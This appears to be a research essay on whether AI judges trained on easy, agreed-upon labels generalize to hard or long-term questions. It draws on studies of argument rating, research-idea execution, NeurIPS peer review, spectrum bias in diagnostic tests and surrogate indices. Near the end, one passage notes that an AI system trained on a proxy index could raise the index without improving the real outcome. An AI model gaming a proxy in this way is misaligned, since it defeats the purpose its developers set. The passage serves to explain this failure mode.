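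Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, suggest another explanation. They rated 951 critiques of texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety, then measured how well models reproduced the ratings. Of ten models, six did better with extended reasoning than without it, three did worse and one did the same, and the differences were mostly small compared with the uncertainty. Their best guess is that companies train models to reason mainly on mathematics and programming, and that this skill doesn't generalize to conceptual questions.

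Leike guesses that the problem lies in the labelled tasks, while Cooper and colleagues attribute it to the models' training. The TASTE result fits the second explanation somewhat better, because extra reasoning on the same 92 pairs helped one recent model but not the others. Cooper and colleagues tested only models from 2025 or earlier. If they are right, better labels alone won't solve the problem, and developers will also need ways to train reasoning on questions without an answer key.

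### Judging arguments instead of conclusions

Cooper and colleagues chose to rate critiques because they think people can often agree on whether an objection is good even if they disagree about the conclusion. One of their texts claims to derive a moral duty from facts alone. It argues that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

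One critique is based on the objection that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave it between 0 and 0.05 out of 1. The premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes, so someone could accept it without accepting any moral claim. Claude Opus 4 gave the critique 0.9, calling the hidden "ought" a well-known fallacy. The objection would be right about many arguments of this kind, and the model apparently recognized the pattern without checking whether it applied to this one. The raters gave almost full marks to a different critique, according to which the moral claim enters through the second premise, because vouching for all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs includes vouching for her moral ones.

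In one trial, four to six people separately rated each of 52 critiques, then discussed their ratings over seven or eight hours of meetings. Cooper and colleagues measured how far each person's ratings were from the final average on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance was 0.08 to 0.13 before discussion and 0.06 to 0.07 afterwards, compared with 0.17 for GPT-5, the best model. Only three large disagreements remained. The raters came to agree closely on the strength of one critique even though they disagreed about its conclusion.

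TASTE got agreement by removing most of its pairs. The raters in Cooper and colleagues' study kept all 52 critiques and asked a narrower question about each. Cooper and colleagues also deliberately added hard cases, choosing critiques on which their best automatic judges disagreed. Their method could therefore extend reliable labels to questions that a filter for agreement would remove, but it takes a lot of experts' time.

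Ratings in the middle of the scale were harder to settle than those near the ends. Cooper and colleagues also warn that a judge could score well by recognizing style, because the long critiques they wrote themselves are almost always strong and the model-written ones are disproportionately weak. They assume that skill at recognizing good objections to a theory helps with the further task of deciding whether the theory is true.

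### Ideas before and after someone tries them

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas that experts had already scored. People had written 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the other 24. Most of the ideas were new ways of prompting language models. Si and colleagues assigned the ideas at random within each researcher's preferred topics, and let the researchers change experimental details but not the core method. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project and wrote a short paper about it. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers without knowing whether each idea came from a person or an AI system.

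| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure before anyone tried them, and lower on every measure afterwards. With so few projects, the final difference could be due to chance, but the difference in how far the scores fell is statistically clearer. A judge trained on the first set of scores would have learned to prefer the AI ideas, which the executed projects did not support.

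Reviewers' comments help explain the change. At the idea stage, many reviewers assumed the method would work, writing for example that a project would be exciting if the experiments showed an improvement. Once they had the results, they considered whether the method did work, whether the researchers had compared it with strong alternatives, and how much computing it needed. Weaknesses in these areas are hard to see in a proposal. Some AI ideas also lost an attractive feature when the researchers replaced large studies with native speakers or other experts with automatic tests, to save time and money. But the result was the same when Si and colleagues left out the six affected ideas.

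These results are a warning about Leike's earlier suggestion that a person can say at once whether a research direction looks good, which would use judgments from the idea stage as a training proxy. The steady averages for the human ideas don't mean that reviewers had picked out the right ones. In most cases, an idea's score before execution was only weakly correlated with its score afterwards, and for excitement about AI ideas the correlation was moderately negative. The correlations are probably weak partly because of noise, since a few reviewers give only a rough measure of an idea. The later scores are also expert opinions, but of a finished project rather than a plan.

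The labels in TASTE also come from the idea stage. Baig and colleagues asked several models which proposal in each pair a two-person team was more likely to complete, and the researchers' labels tended to favour the other proposal. The researchers may have been right, since their instructions said an idea didn't have to fit the available time perfectly. But feasibility is one of the things that reviewers in Si and colleagues' study almost entirely overlooked until someone had carried out the ideas.

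### Review scores and later citations

In 2014, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two separate committees review about a tenth of its submissions. Cortes and Lawrence, who had chaired the conference's review process, report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) that the committees reached different decisions on 43 of 166 papers. Each committee accepted about half of the papers that the other accepted, compared with a little under a quarter if both had chosen at random. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports similar results from a repeat of the experiment at the 2021 conference. *The Review Lottery* (2026) puts the rate of conflicting decisions at 25.9% in 2014 and 23.0% in 2021.

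More consistent decisions would not necessarily be better. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could be consistent because both favour papers with many references. They add that when mistakes are unavoidable, inconsistent ones may be preferable, because consistent mistakes can shut out a whole type of paper. Consistent mistakes are also more harmful than inconsistent ones in training labels.

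To see whether the reviewers were right, Cortes and Lawrence counted each paper's citations seven years later, using a logarithmic scale so that a few very famous papers wouldn't dominate. The table gives the correlations for three reviewer scores.

| Reviewers' score | Between the two committees | With later citations, accepted papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Potential impact | 0.27 | 0.16 |
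| Reviewer's confidence | 0.39 | 0.25 |

The quality score was the main basis for accepting papers, and the committees agreed on it more than on anything else. But among the 414 accepted papers, it had no detectable relationship with citations. The impact score, which rated whether a paper was different enough from typical submissions to have a major impact, predicted citations slightly better. The committees agreed on it much less, partly because it allowed only two answers. A developer who selected labels by how well experts agree would keep the quality scores and discard the impact scores. That could be a mistake if the goal is to predict which accepted papers will be influential, though the difference between 0.05 for quality and 0.16 for impact is small enough to be partly chance.

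Reviewers' confidence predicted citations best of all. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that reviewers are more confident about clearly written papers, which other researchers are also more likely to cite. If so, TASTE's filter for strong confidence may favour proposals that are easy to follow, whether or not they are better.

Cortes and Lawrence also traced 680 rejected papers, most of which had appeared elsewhere. Among these, the correlation between quality score and citations was 0.22. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. The most cited rejected paper has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

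Some of this drop occurs because accepted papers all have high scores, which leaves less variation to predict citation impact from. The drop alone therefore doesn't prove that judging good papers is a different task from judging bad ones. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve, the conference accepts the top quarter, and an extra point goes with the same rise in citation impact everywhere on the scale. A correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers would then imply one of about 0.15 among accepted papers. The actual figure is about two standard errors below that, so the narrower range of scores probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

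Studies of grant applications point to the same problem. Li and Agha (2015), in *Big Names or Big Ideas*, found that among projects funded by the US National Institutes of Health, those with better review scores went on to produce more publications, citations and patents. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the data using only the applications with scores in the best fifth, and found that the scores poorly predicted which of these would be most productive. Both findings can be true, as with the automatic judges that do well on distant pairs and badly on close ones. Reviewers may be able to tell a strong application from a middling one without being able to rank the strong ones, which an agency must do when it can fund only one application in ten.

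Citations are a weak measure of truth. Cortes and Lawrence note that they don't capture a paper's use in industry, its influence on public policy or its effect on public understanding. Citation counts also depend on the size of the field and the fame of the authors, and they include citations from people who think the paper is wrong. Acceptance at a leading conference brings a paper readers it might not otherwise have had. The people who cite a paper also come from the same community as its reviewers. If physicists in 1890 had counted citations over the next seven years, sound work on the aether would have done well, even though the aether doesn't exist.

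### Whether novelty makes research harder to judge

Some evidence suggests that experts undervalue novel proposals. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran a grant competition at a university and randomly assigned evaluators to proposals. The evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. The study did not measure the proposals' results, and many of the novel proposals may have been worse bets.

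In *Is Novel Research Worth Doing?*, Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) found that a large group of biology and physics journals were more likely to accept papers that cited unusual combinations of sources. Reviewers didn't disagree about these papers noticeably more than about others, and the papers later received more citations. This counts against the claim that novelty makes research harder to judge.

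The two studies may conflict because reviewers can see the results in a submitted paper but have to imagine those of a proposal. They might welcome a new idea that has been shown to work and still be wary of an untried one. An unusual reference list is also a much milder form of novelty than rejecting the aether.

The researchers who scored proposals for TASTE also seem to have liked novelty. When Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more novel, the answers correlated with the researchers' preferences at 0.36 to 0.51, but with the models' own preferences at only −0.22 to 0.12. The models could partly tell which ideas were new but gave this little weight when choosing. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites a similar result for paper reviews, where models focused too much on technical validity and focused less on novelty than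 experts did.

The argument holds only if experts judge novel work less accurately than routine work, or if a criterion learned from routine work fails on novel work. A steady preference for or against novelty would not be enough, because a developer who knew about it could correct for it. The two NeurIPS committees agreed much less about which papers were unusual enough to matter than about quality, which suggests that such judgments are less reliable, but the journal study suggests that they aren't. Neither study compares reviewers' accuracy on novel and routine proposals. That would require carrying out a random sample of both kinds, including proposals that the reviewers rejected.

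Leike describes something similar in *Alignment is not solved* as a way around AI systems' lack of research taste. Developers could let the systems try many ideas, including ones an expert would consider uninteresting, then filter the findings and have the systems replicate the most interesting results many times. The same experiments could supply labels for proposals that reviewers can't judge in advance, as long as each project is cheap and quick to run. They would not help the laboratory head, whose two programmes would each take about ten years.

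## Medical tests tried on clear-cut patients

Doctors also make judgments that they can check only later or with difficulty, and medical researchers have measured what happens when a test is evaluated only on easy cases. The usual shortcut is to try a new test on one group of patients who plainly have the disease and another of healthy volunteers. The researchers already know the right answers for both groups, so the study is quick and cheap. But doctors need the test for patients with vague symptoms, who may have the disease or something milder that resembles it.

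Trying a test on clear-cut patients causes spectrum bias, which makes the test look more accurate than it is for patients whose diagnosis is uncertain. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, describe the typical participants as "the sickest of the sick" and the "healthiest of the healthy". The test seems to rarely miss the disease because the patients are very sick, and to rarely give false alarms because the volunteers are very healthy. UCSF's textbook chapter *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* attributes this to recruitment, because researchers who start with people whose diagnosis they already know tend to get clear-cut cases.

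### Measuring a test's accuracy

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive. Specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. The diagnostic odds ratio combines the two:

diagnostic odds ratio = (sensitivity / (1 − sensitivity)) ÷ ((1 − specificity) / specificity)

The first bracket gives the odds of a positive result in someone who has the disease, and the second gives the odds in someone who doesn't. A useless test has a ratio of 1. A test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a ratio of 81, since the odds are 9 to 1 in people with the disease and 1 to 9 in people without it.

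Carcinoembryonic antigen, or CEA, is a protein that many bowel cancers release into the blood. FPnotebook, a reference site for doctors, gives the share of patients with raised CEA at each stage of the disease. The table combines these shares with an assumed specificity of 90%.

| Stage of the cancers | Sensitivity | Diagnostic odds ratio | Right verdicts if half the people have cancer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
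| Spread to distant organs (Dukes D) | 75% | 27 | 82.5% |
| Spread to lymph nodes (Dukes C) | 50% | 9 | 70% |
| Earlier (Dukes A or B) | under 25% | under 3 | under 57.5% |

Every row uses the same blood test and the same people without cancer. A study of patients with advanced cancer would report a ratio of 27, but the ratio would be below 3 for a doctor looking for early cancers.

How often a positive result is right also depends on how common the disease is. Pavlou and colleagues point out that a study that recruits people with and without the disease separately can't measure this, because the researchers choose how many ill people to include. If 50 of 10,000 people have an early bowel cancer, a test with 25% sensitivity and 90% specificity finds about 12 of them and gives 995 false alarms.

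### A blood test for bowel cancer

Thomson, Krupey and colleagues introduced the CEA blood test in *The Radioimmunoassay of Circulating Carcinoembryonic Antigen of the Human Digestive System* (1969) and described it as highly specific. The test detected CEA in 35 of 36 patients with cancer of the colon or rectum, but not in healthy people or patients with diseases outside the digestive system.

Doctors at the Cleveland Clinic then tried the test on a wider range of patients, using materials from the original laboratory. In 1972, LeBel, Deodhar and Brown reported in *Evaluation of a radioimmunoassay for carcinoembryonic antigen of the human digestive system* that their first attempt had detected only 65% of colon and rectal cancers. Changes to the method raised this to 82% but also made false alarms more common. Among patients with diverticulitis, an inflammation of small pouches in the bowel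 wall, the share with false alarms rose from 33% to about two-thirds.

In their data, the test's measured accuracy depended heavily on which people without cancer were used for comparison. The improved test was positive in 46 of 56 patients with colon or rectal cancer and in 2 of 14 healthy people, which gives a diagnostic odds ratio of about 28. It was also positive in 28 of 38 patients with inflammatory bowel disease or diverticulitis. Replacing the healthy people with these patients lowers the ratio to 1.6 (95% interval 0.6 to 4.4), so the test may not have helped at all in distinguishing cancer from these conditions.

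Another group had tested 41 patients with colitis, and the only one who tested positive turned out to have cancer. LeBel and colleagues thought the results might differ because their own patients were extremely ill and needed surgery, while most of the other group's were outpatients. If so, the test could look good or bad even among patients with the same non-cancerous disease, depending on how ill they were.

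LeBel and colleagues found no link between CEA and the size or stage of a cancer, although the other group did. Doctors have since concluded that the test misses too many early cancers. A CancerNetwork commentary reports little disagreement that it is useless for screening, and adds that CEA can also be high in other diseases and in smokers who seem healthy. Critics in 1978 gave CEA as one of two examples of tests that had disappointed doctors after early optimism. They thought that including a broader range of patients in the early studies might have prevented this.

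Doctors did come to use the test to monitor patients after surgery for bowel cancer, as LeBel and colleagues had suggested. If a patient's CEA was high before the operation and normal after it, a later rise may mean that the cancer has returned.

### When any sign of illness will do

Many signs, including weight loss and tiredness, distinguish people with advanced bowel cancer from healthy volunteers. In a study with only those two groups, the criteria "has bowel cancer" and "is seriously ill" classify everyone the same way. Recruiting another thousand people from these groups would not distinguish the two criteria, but adding a few dozen patients with inflamed bowels might.

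A wide margin need not change what the right answer depends on, and it doesn't here, since a patient has bowel cancer if she has a malignant tumour in her bowel, whatever its stage. But it can let a test succeed by detecting something else, just as a judge could tell coherent essays from incoherent ones by counting spelling mistakes. A sign of advanced disease may depend on how far the tumour has spread, in which case it will be faint or absent in early disease. Some tumours never produce the sign. According to FPnotebook, for example, CEA doesn't rise in poorly differentiated tumours, whose cells have lost much of their resemblance to normal tissue.

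Some tests stay accurate when clear-cut patients are left out. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* pooled studies of a rapid tuberculosis test, then excluded four that had recruited people nobody suspected of having the disease. The remaining five gave a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%, close to the results from all the studies, although the interval for sensitivity was wide (59% to 92%). This is probably because the test detects DNA from the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. A patient whose back pain has another cause lacks that DNA, just as a healthy person does.

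### How much clear-cut patients inflate the results

Researchers have estimated the average effect by comparing studies of the same test that recruited patients in different ways. Pavlou and colleagues cite an analysis of 184 studies in which recruiting ill people and controls separately made the diagnostic odds ratio about three times as high as recruiting from a clinical population did. In a later analysis of 487 studies, the more extreme design of comparing severe cases with healthy controls gave a ratio 4.9 times as high.

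The table shows what these figures would mean for a test that seemed to have 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, if both fell equally.

| Analysis | Inflation of the odds ratio (95% interval) | Actual sensitivity and specificity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 184 studies | 3.0 (2.0 to 4.5) | 84% (81% to 86%) |
| 487 studies | 4.9 (0.6 to 37) | 80% (60% to 92%) |

The estimate of 3.0 is reasonably precise, but the larger figure is not, because only five of the 487 studies used the extreme design and they covered only two tests. The inflation was severe for a laboratory test for one class of bacterial infection and much smaller for a questionnaire about alcohol abuse. The interval around the larger figure allows anything from no inflation to so much that the test is actually little better than guessing.

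Milder selection had smaller effects. Studies that didn't enrol every eligible patient in order of arrival had odds ratios about 1.5 times as high (interval 1.0 to 2.1), perhaps because they left out complicated cases. Selection can also make a test look worse. Studies limited to patients whom doctors had referred for the test had odds ratios about half as high (0.3 to 0.9). The researchers suggest that doctors may treat obviously ill patients without testing them and never test those who are obviously well, which would leave the easy cases out of these studies.

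*Accuracy of Presepsin in Sepsis Diagnosis* shows a small drop in accuracy. It measured how often presepsin, a blood marker, would rank a random patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, above a random person without it. Guessing would give 50%. The figure was 90% in six trials whose controls included healthy people, and 85% in four trials where all the controls were ill with a similar inflammatory reaction but no infection.

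Most of these results fit the weak version of the argument. Success on clear-cut patients overstated how well a test would do in the clinic, but it was still evidence that the test worked. The CEA results in patients with inflamed bowels come closer to the strong version, though critics chose CEA as an example because it had failed.

The averages probably understate the drop on the hardest cases, because ordinary clinics also see some clear-cut patients. Pavlou and colleagues describe a pooled analysis of MRI for ruptured breast implants. Accuracy, presumably measured by the odds ratio, was twice as high in studies of women with symptoms as in studies that mixed women with and without symptoms, and 14 times as high as in studies of women without symptoms. For a test that seemed to be 90% accurate, a twofold drop in the odds ratio would lower accuracy to 86%, and a fourteenfold drop would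 lower it to about 71%.

### The same shortcut in medical AI

Developers of diagnostic AI often start with clear-cut patients because their data is easy to collect and has definite labels. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (2026) warns that vendors' image collections may contain more obvious disease than would be seen in a screening programme, which can inflate the reported accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence–Enhanced Electrocardiography for the Diagnosis of Heart Failure* (2026) reviewed AI systems that look for one type of heart failure in recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The most common concern about bias was how the studies selected patients. Several recruited ill people and controls separately or used narrow groups such as men in the military.

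*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2026) concludes that comparing an AI system with doctors on a fixed set of cases gives little indication of how it will handle patients as they arrive, some with uncertain symptoms. QUADAS-3, a checklist for judging studies of medical tests, came out in February 2026. According to the University of Bristol, it now includes an "ideal test accuracy trial" to help judge a study's bias and its relevance to the question at hand. A developer could similarly describe the ideal test of an AI judge, including the hard instances it should contain, before looking at how the judge did on the easy ones.

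### Finding out the truth about doubtful patients

The remedy is to test the patients doctors are unsure about, then use a better, more expensive reference test, such as a biopsy, an operation or several years of follow-up, to find out which of them have the disease. Researchers enrol every patient who meets the entry conditions during a set period, so that they can't pick the convenient ones. In one study that did this, ultrasound scans by emergency clinicians had 70% sensitivity and 89% specificity for blood clots in the leg. Studies without this rule had reported 100% sensitivity and at least 91.8% specificity. Pavlou and colleagues suggest these figures may be higher because the studies left out difficult patients or ambiguous results.

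Using the reference test only on patients with a positive first result saves money but distorts estimates of the first test's accuracy. Suppose an AI judge reviews 1,000 research proposals, 100 of which have a serious flaw. It flags 60 of those and 90 of the sound ones, so its sensitivity is 60% and its specificity 90%. Experts then investigate all 150 flagged proposals but only a random tenth of the rest, which would contain, on average, 4 flawed proposals and 81 sound ones. Among the proposals they investigate, the judge seems to have a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 47%. The developer can correct this by counting each unflagged proposal they investigated ten times, but not if they investigated only the flagged ones.

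Pavlou and colleagues recommend counting an ambiguous test result as a miss if the patient has the disease and as a false alarm if she doesn't. In a pooled analysis of heart scans, this lowered a summary score from 0.96–0.99 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect. An AI judge that declines to answer the hardest questions would also score too well if its developer left those questions out of the score.

The people who determine the correct diagnosis must also do so without seeing the test result. One study of blocked brain shunts, which drain fluid from around the brain, used the surgeons' decision to operate as its reference. The surgeons had looked at the scans being evaluated before they decided, so the two agreed partly because the scans had influenced the decision.

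A reference test can be wrong. An early study of chest scans for COVID-19 put their specificity at 25%, measured against a laboratory test that can miss recent infections. Any infection that the scan caught and the laboratory test missed would have counted as a false alarm. Similarly, an AI judge that was better than its human graders would be marked wrong when it correctly disagreed with them.

Waiting longer can correct some of these mistakes. In studies of scans for early multiple sclerosis, average follow-up ranged from 7 months to 14 years, and the shorter studies tended to underestimate specificity. Researchers record a correct positive scan as a false alarm if the patient's disease becomes clear only after the study ends. Drug trials that use early measurements in place of later outcomes run a related risk.

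### When no reference test exists

Begg and McNeil (1988) listed the lack of a definitive reference test as one source of bias in studies of new scans. Many fuzzy tasks, such as choosing between ten-year research programmes, normally lack such a test too.

A developer may then use a second panel of experts as the reference, or give the first panel more time. This helps if the experts judged hastily or missed something in the text. But a second panel usually has much the same training and reads the same proposal, so it doesn't gain new evidence the way a doctor does from a biopsy.

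Medical researchers sometimes combine several imperfect tests into one reference standard. This works best when the tests make different mistakes, because shared mistakes can make a poor test look excellent. Suppose an AI judge and a panel of experts each label hard proposals as good or bad, and each is right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 68% of the proposals. If the judge has learned the panel's misconceptions and makes the same mistakes, they agree on every proposal, even though the judge is still wrong about 20% of them.

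## Short-term outcomes as a guide to long-term ones

When doctors can't wait years to learn whether a treatment prolongs life, they often judge it by an early sign, such as whether a tumour has shrunk. Schools use test scores in place of later earnings, and technology companies often decide whether to keep a new feature after an experiment lasting two weeks or less. These early effects are easy to judge because they follow soon and directly from the choice. Long-term effects come at the end of a longer causal chain, so they can depend on things that don't affect the early ones.

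Researchers have compared some early signs with the long-term outcomes that followed. In one medical trial, the early sign was disastrously misleading. Early signs have been better predictors in job training and online services, where researchers had records of many past cases. Forecasts of events decades away are harder to assess because few of the outcomes are known yet.

### Irregular heartbeats and sudden death

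After a heart attack, many patients have premature beats, which start too early and in the wrong part of the heart. Patients with frequent premature beats are more likely to die suddenly. According to the *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias*, doctors therefore prescribed drugs to suppress the beats, without good evidence that this prevented deaths. They could quickly see whether a drug suppressed the beats by counting them on a portable monitor.

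The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial began in 1987 to find out whether suppressing premature heartbeats saved lives. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that the trial's patients had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six premature beats an hour. The investigators checked that a drug suppressed a patient's premature beats before assigning the patient at random to the drug or a placebo. The drug had therefore already worked in every patient in the comparison, judged by the early sign of fewer premature beats.

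In 1989 the investigators stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients on them were dying. Journal Watch (1991) summarized the final results, which covered an average of ten months per patient.

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Irregular heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
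| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

That is about one additional death for every 21 patients treated.

Premature beats may be mainly a symptom of damaged heart muscle, which can also cause fatal rhythms. If so, suppressing the beats would not remove the danger. This could explain why the drugs failed to save lives, but not why more patients died on them, so the drugs must also have affected survival in some other way. They block the sodium channels that help carry electrical signals through the heart, and slowing those signals in scarred muscle can make a dangerous rhythm more likely to persist. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* attributes the deaths to scarring and a continuing shortage of blood to the heart muscle. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* adds that rhythm problems and blood shortages were about equally common in both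 groups but more often fatal in patients taking the drugs. The investigators considered the mechanism unknown.

Counting premature beats would not detect any of this. An AI judge trained on a million correct verdicts about whether a drug suppressed premature beats would have learned to recommend encainide and flecainide.

The trial continued with a third drug, moricizine. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) explains that the investigators changed the entry rules to find patients at greater risk of serious rhythm problems. They again stopped the trial early because more patients were dying on the drug.

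Doctors then extended the warning about flecainide to related drugs and to patients with other kinds of heart disease. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that this went beyond the evidence, because the trial had enrolled only a narrow, high-risk group. Even a long-term result may not apply to patients unlike those in the trial.

### Combining several early measures

The heart trial is famous because it went so badly, so it can't show how often early signs mislead. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) develops a more careful way to use early signs, and other researchers have since tested the method on many experiments.

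Their method uses two sets of data. One comes from an experiment, where researchers know who received the treatment and what happened soon afterwards, but not the long-term outcome. The other contains records of people whose early and long-term outcomes are both known, though researchers may not know whether these people received the treatment. From these records, the researchers learn to predict the long-term outcome from the early ones and from people's backgrounds. This prediction is the surrogate index. They then calculate it for everyone in the experiment:

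estimated long-term effect = average index of treated people − average index of untreated people

Suppose smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In past records, each extra point in mathematics goes with a 0.5-point rise in the percentage of pupils who finish high school, and each extra point in reading with a 1-point rise. The estimated effect of smaller classes on graduation is then 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1, or 4 percentage points. (These figures are invented.)

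The key assumption, called surrogacy, is that the treatment acts on the long-term outcome only through the measured early ones. If smaller classes also improve pupils' social skills but the researchers measure only test scores, the index misses part of the benefit. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that surrogacy also requires that no hidden cause affects both the early and the long-term outcomes. Both requirements probably failed for the heart drugs, because the drugs seem to have affected survival other than through premature beats, and damaged heart muscle could cause both premature beats and death.

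Athey and colleagues also assume comparability, which means that people with the same early outcomes and background have the same long-term prospects in the records as in the experiment. This rules out concept shift between the two. The records must also include people like those in the experiment, which is the overlap that reweighting needs.

### Job training over nine years

Athey and colleagues tested the index on GAIN, a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. A randomized trial in Riverside had assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a comparison group. Over 36 quarters of follow-up, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points (standard error 1.2).

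Athey and colleagues set aside Riverside's long-term outcomes and tried to recover the 6.4 from early data on employment, earnings and welfare payments. They built the index from the records of 13,725 people at three other Californian sites, ignoring who had received training there. The table compares the index's estimates with those from assuming that the average effect so far would last, all in percentage points.

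| Quarters of early data | Assuming the effect so far will last | Surrogate index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

The programme's effect was large at first and then faded, so assuming at six quarters that it would last gave an estimate nearly twice the true figure. The index accounted for the fading because people at the other sites had also found jobs and lost them again. It was about as accurate for earnings. From six quarters of data, it estimated an effect of $239 a quarter, and the true effect was $249.

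Six quarters of data were enough for an accurate estimate, but Athey and colleagues could confirm that only because they had the nine-year result. An official using the index after three quarters would have got an estimate a third too low and could not have detected the error from the early data.

With the full data, the researchers could also check surrogacy, the assumption that the programme worked only through the early outcomes. If it held, treated and untreated people with the same early outcomes should do equally well later. When the researchers accounted for only the first quarter's outcomes, treated people still had an employment rate 5.2 percentage points higher than untreated people over the nine years. When they accounted for the first six quarters, the difference was 0.4 points, which could easily be chance. The samples were not fully comparable, because people in Riverside did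 about 1.1 points worse than people elsewhere with the same outcomes over those six quarters. This probably did little harm, since a shortfall that applies equally to treated and untreated people cancels out when the two groups are compared.

Without the surrogacy assumption, the same six quarters of data would have been compatible with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise. The accuracy of the index therefore depended on an assumption that nobody could test until long-term results were available. The assumption does not always hold. In nine long-running trials of development programmes, the index underestimated long-term benefits by 0.05 standard deviations on average, perhaps because researchers had not measured every route by which the programmes helped.

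### Two hundred experiments at Netflix

In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested the index on 200 Netflix experiments with changes to the company's personalization algorithms. The experiments included 1,098 variants, each shown to a random group of members. The researchers compared the conclusions from a 14-day index with those from measuring the outcome directly for 63 days.

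The two verdicts agreed about 95% of the time, but always predicting "no clear effect" would have been right about 79% of the time, because that share of variants had no statistically clear effect after 63 days. The results for beneficial variants are more informative. The index identified 65% of the variants that were clearly beneficial at 63 days. Of the variants it identified, 79% were clearly beneficial and none were clearly harmful.

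Zhang and colleagues argue that a company could accept these errors because shorter experiments let it try more ideas. It would need to run about 50% more experiments to make up for the good variants it missed, and shortening each experiment from two months to two weeks would let it run up to four times as many.

These conditions were favourable because 63 days is short for a long-term outcome, and the outcome was a daily average over the whole period, so the first 14 days made up 22% of it. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used a longer period and still found that, after the first month, estimates from an index were indistinguishable from those based on 18 months of actual revenue.

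*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) pools the knowledge of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities on this problem. Most thought that early and long-term effects rarely go in opposite directions but often differ in size. At Pinterest, for example, a notification badge raised the number of daily users by 7% at first and by 2.5% in the long run.

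The reversals they did know of mostly involved particular kinds of change, such as changes to the quality of what users see. Facebook stopped applying some of its quality rules, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. YouTube made the opposite change and ranked "trashy" videos lower. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in the comparison group.

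### What past cases supply

The people at the other GAIN sites already had nine-year outcomes, which showed how much weight to give each early measure. Long-term experiments can also show whether changing an early measure changes the later outcome, which ordinary records can't. People who watch a lot of films this month will probably watch a lot next year, but this may be because they have more free time. If so, persuading someone else to watch more this month might not have a lasting effect. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month experiment at Pandora, a music service, in which methods based on ordinary records often gave inaccurate estimates of the long-term effect of advertising and sometimes got its direction wrong.

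The surrogate index therefore differs from relying on easy labels alone, because it learns how to weigh the early signs from past cases whose long-term outcomes are known. Those cases are hard instances whose correct answers eventually became available. The index's success is evidence that early signs can carry a good deal of information about the long term, contrary to the strong version of the argument. But someone with only the early signs would not know how to weigh them.

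New kinds of intervention take away much of this advantage. Athey and colleagues give the example of an index built from informative advertisements, where clicks often lead to purchases. If a company then tries a clickbait advertisement, clicks rise but purchases don't. Also measuring time spent on the website would reduce the index's error, but someone would first have to think of a way the new advertisement might differ from the old ones.

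Sigerson and colleagues report general agreement that an index works well only for experiments like those it was built from. An index built from experiments with notifications could be very misleading for changes to how a platform ranks posts. An index can also stop working once people try to raise it. If activity after seven days has predicted activity after sixty, a team can raise the seven-day figure by sending everyone a notification on the seventh day, without increasing activity on the sixtieth. Training an AI system to score well on an index would likewise reward it for raising the index without improving the long-term outcome.

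The record of past cases is also incomplete. Companies usually stop experiments early when the effects are very large, especially when they are very bad, so few long-term results exist for such changes. Sigerson and colleagues also say that systematic public evidence on how effects change over time is scarce, so their view that reversals are rare rests partly on professional judgment. They conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long-term experiment, and that even a few are valuable for checking an index.

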